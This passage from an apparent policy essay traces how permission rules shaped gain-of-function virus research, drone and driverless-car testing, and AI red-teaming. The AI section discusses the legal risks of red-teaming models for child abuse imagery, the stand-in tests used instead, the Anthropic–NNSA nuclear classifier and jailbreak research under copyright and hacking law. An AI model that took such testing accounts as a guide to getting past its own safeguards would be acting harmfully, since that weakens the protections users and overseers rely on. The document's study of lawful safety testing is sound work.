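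In February 2022 the government asked its biosecurity board whether these rules worked. The board's report, NSABB (2023), recommended extending federal review to less transmissible or less deadly pathogens and ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. The White House adopted much of this in a policy of May 2024 and gave universities a year to prepare. Under NIH's instructions, a researcher would first decide whether a project might be covered, a university committee would then assess it, and the agency would check the assessment.

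| Rule | What triggered it | Who first decided whether it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | Funding agency; from 2015 the university too |
| Funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Flu, SARS or MERS virus expected to become more dangerous | NIH staff |
| P3CO review, 2017 | A highly transmissible, highly virulent pathogen, made more so | The institute that wanted to fund the work |
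| Policy of 2024 | A wider set of agents and experiments | The researcher, then a university committee |
| Suspension, 2025 | A new definition of "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Grant holders, then NIH |
| Policy of 2026 | Any agent, if one of seven results is likely and serious harm could follow | The researcher, in a signed statement |

### A day in force, then a freeze

Universities had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which NIH's *News & Announcements* had told them would take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It halted federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. On 7 May, about a day after the 2024 policy took effect, NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function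 research, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025).

The order's definition covered research that could have significant consequences for society by giving a pathogen or toxin certain new characteristics, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*. The order also banned federal money for such work in "countries of concern", which include China. On 18 June a second NIH notice, also called *Implementation Update* (2025), announced that the agency would end or suspend existing projects that met the definition. Grant holders had 12 days, until 30 June, to review all their research against this new and broad definition and report back.

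NIH suspended 40 projects that year. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a sudden epidemic. Some of the others studied antibodies that protect people from deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least several more projects.

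The promised policy was due in early September 2025. When officials missed the deadline, the strongest supporters of restrictions were unhappy too. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that NIH was still paying for risky virus research. Officials issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and released it on 28 July. In the meantime, scientists with suspended grants had no rule to comply with and no procedure for requesting clearance.

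### The 2026 policy

Under the new policy, the government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven results, if serious harm to society could follow. These include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, helping it infect new hosts or evade immunity, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. They also include creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which some scientists fear no immune system could fight.

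Research that only might have such a result can go to the new independent review body. P3CO reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if they thought the benefits justified it. The new body has the narrower task of making sure that a project does not amount to dangerous gain-of-function research. A footnote in the policy still tells officials to weigh a contribution to medicines or vaccines against the possible harm, but researchers must now argue that their work is not really dangerous, rather than that its benefits justify the danger.

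Earlier disputes would have gone differently under this policy. NIH could hardly have funded Fouchier, who set out to make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. EcoHealth's experiments would have been ineligible for funding because they took place in China, regardless of how the chimeric viruses behaved. Boston University could still have paid for its own experiment, but it would have had to evaluate the work against the policy's definitions and, if it met them, report it to its main federal funder within the year.

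The largest change for researchers who prefer not to ask is that they must now submit a signed statement that their project is not covered, and a university official must certify the application. In 2022, Boston University could rely on its own reading of the rules without recording that it had done so. Agencies are also to state in each grant that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from fraud and lets private whistleblowers sue on its behalf. A scientist who is unsure whether a project is covered now has a strong reason to ask for review or propose a different project.

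Critics expect the second response. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. She also raised a more basic objection, that scientists often do experiments because they cannot predict the results. The duty to stop and report unexpected results partly answers that objection, as EcoHealth's stop rule did, but the policy sets no numerical threshold such as tenfold growth.

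Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) likewise feared that the restrictions would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defended the independent body in *The Wall Street Journal*, saying that funding agencies would no longer judge their own projects. Experience under P3CO supports him, because the agencies decided which projects to send to the reviewers and sent almost none.

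The government has tightened the rules on related research. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reported that in October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said conflicted with the programme's purpose. NIH has also drafted a biosafety policy to replace the gene-splicing guidelines of 1976. The draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biological hazards and strengthen the university committees, and is meant to reduce red tape for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October.

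The review body was due by mid-October, 90 days after the policy appeared. The policy gives two different deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) and 180 days (16 January 2027). NIH adopted the shorter one in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) for its own guidance, on which the paused projects depend. In mid-November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the NIH guidance as pending. By then, some of the tuberculosis researchers had waited more than a year to learn whether they could resume work.

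## Testing drones and driverless cars in public, 2011 to 2026

Virologists do their riskiest work in sealed rooms, but developers of drones and driverless cars eventually have to test them in public, among people who have not agreed to take part. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told almost everyone except hobbyists that they needed its approval to fly a drone, but for years it had no practical way of giving that approval. California, by contrast, offered a cheap and fairly simple permit for testing driverless cars, which Uber refused to apply for.

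### Hobbyists could fly and businesses could not

In 1981 the FAA advised model aeroplane hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and to avoid flying near schools, hospitals and churches. Following the advice was voluntary. When small unmanned aircraft became useful for work, some businesses assumed that the advice covered them too. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), a policy notice, told them they were mistaken. Nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft "without specific authority", and the authority depended on who was flying:

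- Hobbyists could rely on the 1981 advice.
- Public bodies needed a certificate of authorization from the FAA.
- Everyone else needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA was issuing only experimental ones, for research, crew training and market surveys, and their holders could not fly for pay.

The FAA had issued five of these experimental certificates. For reasons that had little to do with danger, a photographer who wanted to sell pictures taken from a drone had no permit to apply for, while a hobbyist could fly the same drone over the same field without telling anyone.

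In the notice, the FAA promised to study lighter rules for small, slow aircraft that stayed within their operator's sight. Advisers sent the agency their recommendations in April 2009, but it did not propose a rule until February 2015. Margaret Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in March 2015 that the work had taken much longer than expected because the agency had tried to cover the widest possible range of small drones in one rule (*Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2016).

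### Raphael Pirker and the meaning of "aircraft"

On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a small flying wing with a camera around the University of Virginia. He was being paid to photograph and film the campus, and he had not asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission. The agency alleged that he flew as low as 10 feet and as high as 1,500, went through a tunnel with cars in it, passed within about 100 feet of an active heliport and headed straight for a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 it fined him $10,000 for careless or reckless flying, which would have been illegal even with a permit.

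Pirker argued that rules about aircraft did not apply to a model. In March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, agreed and cancelled the fine. He reasoned that the FAA had always left models to voluntary guidance, and that if a model counted as an aircraft, a paper plane would too. He also held that the 2007 notice was only a statement of policy and could not bind the public, according to *Ruling on Drone Regulation is Only Minor Setback for FAA*, a commentary published by the law firm Wiley.

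The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears challenges to FAA penalties. In June the FAA also published an interpretation of a 2012 law, arguing that the law let it act against anyone flying a model aircraft unsafely, AIN's *FAA Claims Authority Over Unsafe Model Aircraft Flights* (2014) reported. In November the NTSB reversed the judge in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). It held that an aircraft is any device used for flight in the air, "manned or unmanned, large or small", and sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless. He settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting guilt, Insurance Journal (2015) reported.

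The board's reading of "aircraft" is well supported, since the statute defines the word very broadly. But the board declined to go beyond that question, and the case settled before the hearing. Nobody ever ruled on whether the FAA could forbid paid flights by publishing a policy notice, which was what most businesses wanted to know. As it had with Zimmermann's encryption software, the government dropped most of its case, leaving others unsure what was legal.

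The FAA had no approval to give Pirker for paid filming, and if its allegations were true, he endangered the people below. His case therefore does not show that he saved himself trouble by not asking.

### Two journalism schools stop flying

The journalism schools at the University of Missouri and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln also started their drone programmes without asking the FAA, but they thought they were following the rules. Matt Waite founded the Nebraska laboratory in November 2011 to study how reporters could use drones and what legal and ethical problems would follow. In the summer of 2013 the FAA wrote to tell both schools to stop or apply for authorization. Scott Pham, who ran the Missouri programme, told the Student Press Law Center, in *Drone journalists find themselves flying in cloudy legal space* (2014), that the team had followed the rules it believed applied, which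 were those for hobbyists. Because the universities were public, however, the FAA put their drones in the same category as a police department's.

The authorization was a poor fit for journalism. *Midwest journalism schools to seek drone permits*, in the Southeast Missourian, reported that applicants had to say in advance where they would fly, choose an area of no more than two square miles and prove that each drone was airworthy. In April 2014 Missouri instructors still needed a certificate for each class. Poynter (2014) reprinted remarks by Matthew Dickinson of the university, who called that "just silly" because nobody knows 60 to 90 days ahead what news there will be. Waite was more positive, telling sUAS News (*FAA*, 2013) that he saw the permit as a chance to learn more about aviation regulations.

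Missouri moved its drone class indoors, to a livestock centre, and warned students that they would fail if they flew outside. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the school still did not fly outdoors while the FAA appealed Geraghty's ruling in Pirker's case. By being cautious, the school lost at least nine months of outdoor teaching, although its students could legally have made the same flights at the weekend if they were not for a class.

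### Amazon asks, and tests abroad while it waits

On 9 July 2014 Amazon, which wanted to deliver small packages by drone within 30 minutes, asked the FAA for permission to test outdoors near Seattle. Amazon (2014) complained in its application that hobbyists had wide freedom to fly outdoors, while a company could test only indoors or in other countries. By December it had no answer. It warned the FAA that without approval it would have to keep expanding its research abroad, according to Fortune's *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014).

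Amazon received its first approval on 19 March 2015. Five days later Paul Misener, its head of public policy, told US senators that the approval covered a drone the company no longer tested, because its engineers had moved on to better designs while they waited. Amazon had already asked for permission to fly one of the newer models. Misener said that no other country had made the company wait more than a month or two, and that foreign regulators approved a whole category of drones, so engineers could change a design without applying again.

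The FAA took nine months to answer the July application itself, granting it on 8 April 2015 with 28 conditions (FAA, 2015). Amazon could fly only one model, which it had described in a confidential filing, and any other aircraft needed a new request. The drone had to stay below 400 feet, in daylight, in sight of both a licensed pilot and an observer, and generally 500 feet from anyone not involved. The letter authorised "aerial data collection", although Amazon had asked to develop a delivery service. The FAA had evidently reused wording from approvals for film and survey companies. On the day of the approval, Amazon asked to add more test aircraft, and the FAA later agreed in part.

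Misener was lobbying, and his account of how fast foreign regulators moved is the company's own, but other evidence from the hearing supports him. Senator Maria Cantwell said that many members had heard from companies that moved research overseas because they could not get permission in time. John Villasenor, an engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that the six official American test sites did not allow flights that were both automatic and out of the operator's sight. Developers of such drones had to test them indoors or abroad.

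Unlike Martin Cline, who took his gene therapy abroad while a committee was still considering it, Amazon broke no American rule by leaving, and it told the regulator what it was doing. Misener admitted that none of the countries where Amazon had warehouses yet allowed the commercial deliveries it wanted. They had only made it easier to run experiments.

Tying the approval to a single drone model did more damage than the wait for it. A company that redesigns its drone every few months gets little from a permit for one design, even if the permit arrives quickly.

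### From individual requests to a general rule

Amazon applied under Section 333 of an aviation law that Congress passed in 2012, which let the government exempt particular drones from the airworthiness certificate if it decided that they posed no hazard. A company asked for an exemption and then for a second document covering the airspace. The FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and production companies in September 2014, according to AIN's *IG Faults FAA Oversight of Commercial Drone Exemptions* (2016).

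FAA reviews at first took as long as 215 days. In the spring of 2015 the agency began to use contractors and a template, and quickly approved any request that closely resembled one it had already granted. Monthly approvals rose from 34 in March to 314 in May, and for a while the agency met its 120-day target. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reported these figures in *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* eventually listed 5,541 entries.

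The auditors thought the FAA had gained this speed by giving up most of its checking. It relied on what applicants wrote and did not verify that they met the conditions or understood them. Some exemption holders had no pilot's licence or did not realise that they could not fly at night. The FAA recorded only a postal address, often that of the applicant's lawyer, though one operator flew in 12 places across six states in a month. Another operator regularly flew at night. One FAA office had reports of this, but the inspectors who could act on them did not get them until one asked four months later.

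Reported drone sightings, mostly by pilots, also rose, from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015. The increase is weak evidence about the effect of the exemptions, because hobbyists didn't need them and vastly outnumbered the businesses. But it is hard to see what safety the paperwork added by then. Once officials approve every request that looks like the last one, they are in effect applying a general rule, and publishing that rule would be simpler.

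In June 2016 the FAA issued a rule, known as Part 107, for drones under 55 pounds flown for business, research or teaching, according to Wiley's *Summary of Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Final Rules* (2016). Operators had to pass a knowledge test, and most no longer needed an exemption after the rule took effect on 29 August, as McNabb (2016) explained in *Save the Date*. By 2 December, about three months later, the FAA had processed 22,048 applications for the new pilot certificate, roughly four times the number of exemptions it had granted in two years.

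Operators still had to request individual waivers to fly drones at night, over people or out of sight. TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process* reported that the FAA had received more than 1,000 waiver requests and granted more than 300, and that the inspector general was auditing the process.

Flights beyond the operator's sight matter most for delivery, and Misener asked for rules on them in 2015. The FAA has since proposed a general rule, Part 108, which could make such flights routine for deliveries, emergency response and infrastructure inspection, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. By 30 November, the rule had spent 143 days with the White House office that reviews regulations, according to *The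 FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors. It was still under review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

### Uber says the permit does not apply

Companies found it much easier to get permission to test driverless cars in California. From September 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued testing permits for $150. A company needed $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds, and a trained driver in the seat who could take over at once. Twenty companies held permits by December 2016, including Google, Tesla and several large carmakers.

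On 14 December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit. An employee sat behind the wheel of each car. California's DMV told Uber the same day to stop until it had a permit. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, replied that Uber did not need one. California law defined autonomous technology as technology able to drive without a person's physical control or monitoring. He argued that Uber's cars could not yet do that, so they were no more autonomous than a Tesla using its driver-assistance system.

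The definition could be read to exclude cars that needed monitoring, but then almost no test car would have needed the permit. The permit existed for tests with a driver on board, and companies test because their cars are not yet reliable enough to go unwatched.

Uber's case also differed from those of Pirker and the journalism schools, because the regulator had offered to help it through an application that other companies had completed without much trouble. Uber's refusal to apply looks like a stand on principle, or an attempt to keep test results out of public files. On the first day, a camera filmed one of the cars running a red light. Uber blamed the driver, but two months later *The New York Times* reported, from internal documents, that the car had been driving itself.

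On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. The next day the company sent them by truck to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly invited it. Arizona required no special permit, only ordinary registration, insurance and a licensed driver. In March 2017 Uber applied for the California permit after all, and the DMV granted one for two cars, but most of the testing stayed outside California.

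### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber Volvo traveling at about 40 miles an hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving test car.

The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the movement history it needed to predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software identified a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact, but a deliberate one-second delay stopped it from braking. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless emergency stops, and was relying on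 the person in the driving seat to act instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the Uber system was driving.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators from two per car to one a few months earlier. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

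The evidence does not show that Uber's refusal to get a permit in 2016 led to the death fifteen months later. Uber needed no permit in Arizona, where the crash happened, and by then it held one in California. The California permit required neither an examination of the software nor a second operator, so the same car with the same inattentive operator could probably have been driving legally in San Francisco. One death is also far too few to compare the two states' safety.

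The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would prevent crashes and keep their operators attentive, and that experts review it before testing began. A reviewer of Uber's application would have had reason to ask why there was only one operator and what would happen during the one-second delay. Uber might not have answered candidly, given what it had said about the red light.

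Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona eight days after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What permit holders had to report

California's permit did more to inform the public than to screen the cars. Holders had to report every collision within ten days and, once a year, report the number of "disengagements", when the system failed or the driver had to take over for safety. The DMV published both. For the year to November 2017, Waymo, Google's former driverless car project, reported 63 disengagements in about 352,000 miles, or one every 5,600 miles.

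No rule required companies to report comparable figures for Arizona. The public learned how Uber was doing there only after the crash, when *The New York Times* obtained internal documents showing that the company was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention by the operator. Uber's and Waymo's numbers do not measure quite the same thing, since Uber may have counted minor interventions that Waymo would not have, and the roads were different. Even so, a gap that large would have interested Tempe's residents if they had known about it before the crash.

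Disengagement counts are a flawed measure of safety, and companies including Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business, have criticised them. Each company decides which takeovers count, and a company that tests on quiet suburban streets will look better than one that tests downtown. The bigger problem is that the reports depend on each company's honesty.

Cruise had the permits that Uber had once refused to seek. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology and had not at first told officials about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators about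 the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

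## AI safety tests that the law may forbid

Cruise could test its cars legally once it had a permit, but people who test AI models sometimes have no permit to apply for, even when the test itself may be a crime. They usually use red-teaming, which means looking for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it do harm. To learn whether a model will produce something illegal or secret, a red-teamer asks for it in many ways. If the model produces it, the tester now possesses it and may have committed the offence of making it.

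A tester can avoid this by asking for a harmless stand-in, as some biologists do when they culture low-risk bacteria. The test then measures only how the model handles the stand-in, so someone has to argue that it would handle the real thing similarly.

### Sexual images of children

American federal law has no exemption for testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that neither companies nor researchers are protected. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possessing such images, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse for reports of abuse, has federal authority to handle the material.

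The law is not quite absolute, because the US Constitution limits some prosecutions over computer-generated images, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, explained in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). These limits are specific to American law. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) argues that British law would not tolerate a recent American ruling on such images. Even in the United States, the limits are of little use to an AI company, which would have to be prosecuted first and then win a constitutional argument about child abuse images in open court. A company lawyer is unlikely to approve a test on that basis.

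Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues interviewed 52 people and found that legal risk was holding back red-teaming at mainstream AI companies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The 52 included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims, so this finding must rest on a smaller number of people from the industry. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing such images, reports that some American developers test stand-ins and others avoid this kind of testing. Few companies discuss the subject in public. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not say how.

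Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, argues that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can combine the two. The stand-ins depend on this argument, which lets a developer check for each ability separately without requesting an illegal image. Researchers can also lawfully test the obvious remedy, which is to remove one kind of picture from the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had automatically filtered out about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses, the harmless combination that the team used as its test. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) uses the same stand-in.

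This result was useful because it showed, without anyone breaking the law, that a popular safeguard is weaker than it sounds. It cannot show whether a company's other defences, such as training a model to refuse, would hold against someone determined to get the illegal image. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. MIT IMES's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes another attempt to get round the problem. The researchers wanted to audit altered versions of image models but could not lawfully use the standard method of prompting them and checking the output.

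The uncertainty also slows down child-protection work at Thorn. Its engineers have to send work to partners who are legally allowed to store and review abuse images, then wait for feedback when a detection tool malfunctions. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith said the organization would do more red-teaming and research itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. Instead, it drops some of the work and waits for the rest. These are two of the four kinds of chilling effect, and they occur here even though nobody disputes the purpose of the research.

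Pfefferkorn has been asking Congress to fix this, preferably with a narrow statute that lets companies red-team their models for these images without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the President could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though she doubts that these could cover the whole industry. In January 2026, after users had prompted xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of children, she used a *New York Times* article, listed on Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page, to urge immediate congressional hearings. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Six months later,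 *Position* still described prompting a model directly for such images as illegal in the United States.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that offenders would pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would help but would exclude independent academics. She has also met the objection in Congress that making red-teaming safer helps big technology companies, which legislators would rather punish.

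### Britain's authorised testers

British law had the same gap. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the opposition in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they wanted to test for this material, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise testing for child abuse images. He announced in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that this power would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports abuse images online, as possible testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery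 with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, as the law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the sections on testing took effect on 29 June. From that date, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create a defence by regulations, but no company can rely on the defence until those regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that company to use it. The regulations may attach conditions, charge fees to recover the government's costs, and make breaking a condition a crime punishable with a fine. The Secretary of State may also get power to suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

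The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and helped to shape the law, expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the institute will help the Home Office design the conditions. These are meant to stop images leaking, limit each test and protect the wellbeing of people who look at the results. Until the conditions are in place, British developers must rely on the same indirect methods as American ones.

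Parliament in effect chose a licence over a safe harbour, since the government has to approve each tester first. This keeps impostors from claiming the protection, but it also limits the protection to people the government has time to vet. A university researcher who finds a weakness by accident will probably not be among them. The scheme is also national, so an American company with British authorisation would still risk prosecution for running the same test at home.

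AISI also notes that checking a model before release cannot stop offenders from adapting a downloadable one afterwards. The Act separately makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a tool built or adapted for creating abuse images. Testers may need to possess such a tool to find out what it can do, and the UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the testing defence could cover them.

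### Nuclear weapons knowledge

Under the Atomic Energy Act, new information about nuclear weapons design is automatically secret unless the government declassifies it. It is uncertain how far this rule applies to private citizens. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no access to secret documents. The government dropped the case when other people published similar material, so no appeal court ruled on the principle. It is similarly uncertain whether the Act covers a chatbot's answer.

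Even if an AI company were sure of the law, it would have a practical problem. Its staff can ask a model how to build a bomb, but they cannot tell whether the answer is right, and the people who could judge it have security clearances and are not allowed to tell them.

Anthropic went to the government for help, and in April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time a company had put a leading AI model into a top secret environment. The arrangement was narrower than the government's current agreements, under which it tests new models for several dangers at once.

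After a year of red-teaming, the two sides built a filter together. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains who did what:

1. NNSA staff questioned the models in a secure setting, where they could compare the answers with classified knowledge.
2. They drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a level of classification that Anthropic's team could see.
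3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts e-mail.
4. Anthropic generated test conversations from examples that the NNSA supplied, and ran the classifier on them.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic revised it and repeated the cycle.

Using invented conversations meant that Anthropic did not have to share its users' messages and the NNSA did not have to reveal secrets about nuclear weapons.

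The list of warning signs is the cleverest part. The NSA never gave Hellman the list of sensitive subjects he asked for, but the NNSA got around a similar difficulty by describing suspicious questions without giving the answers.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in its tests, raised no false alarms, and was 96.2% accurate overall. These figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so about 80 were harmless. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a filter that wrongly flags 2 or 3% of innocent nuclear discussions could easily raise none in 80 conversations. Since real attempts to get help with a bomb must be very rare, most of the conversations that such a filter flagged would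 be innocent.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, the classifier flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as being about current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. The company says the classifier works well on real conversations but published no accuracy figure for them. It also did not report what the NNSA had learned about how much Claude knew, which the tests were originally meant to find out.

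Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could make the same arrangement with the NNSA. The arrangement seems to have worked well for a company with a model the government wanted to examine. A graduate student who wondered whether a downloadable model could reveal dangerous information about warheads would have less to offer in exchange for the NNSA's time.

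### Getting round a model's protections

In the third group of tests, researchers try to get past a model's restrictions to see whether it will give biased, dangerous or abusive answers. These tests involve no forbidden images or secrets, but researchers worry about laws written to stop hackers and pirates. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. Most AI companies' terms of service also ban attempts to defeat their safeguards, and the companies can close the account of anyone who tries.

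Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already had one, and in the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI testing asked for a similar exemption for research into bias and other harmful output. Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, described finding a flaw that made a new version of a major image generator consistently produce nude images of people who had not consented. He said the lack of clear legal protection discouraged people like him from doing this work.

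The office refused the exemption, although it accepted that the research was valuable. It concluded that the obstacles researchers complained of came mostly from companies' control over their services, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not remove them. A company could still close a researcher's account, for example. The office also indicated that several common ways of testing a model did not involve breaking a digital lock.

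The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed that second point. An applicant who learns that the rule does not apply, as Karn did with his printed book, has done nearly as well as one who gets an exemption. But the centre thinks section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security, and it notes that both the Copyright Office and the Justice Department acknowledged this gap in protection. Because of the three-year cycle, anyone refused in 2024 cannot get a new exemption before October 2027, by which time the models they wanted to study will be out of date.

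The Justice Department had already addressed part of the problem in May 2022 by telling federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Researchers don't have to apply to be covered. Mithani reports that the risk of prosecution had previously discouraged researchers from reporting flaws. Pfefferkorn cites the policy as a model for the letter she wants on child abuse images.

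The Justice Department's policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it cannot stop a state from bringing charges or a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it. The word "security" is also an awkward fit for much AI research. Someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing another user's data has found a security flaw, but it is less clear whether someone who shows that the chatbot gives worse advice to women has found one.

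Company promises could cover some of what the government's policy leaves out. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, well before any legal dispute begins. The paper's review of seven leading developers found that their policies often discouraged outside testing and that companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. After seeing a draft of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI widened its own promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear.

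A company has reasons to hesitate besides fear of embarrassment. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, warns that people may misread the number of failures in a test if they do not know how the testers worked. A researcher who tried ten thousand prompts will find more failures than one who tried ten. But companies could publish better explanations, and the risk of misreading does not justify closing accounts.

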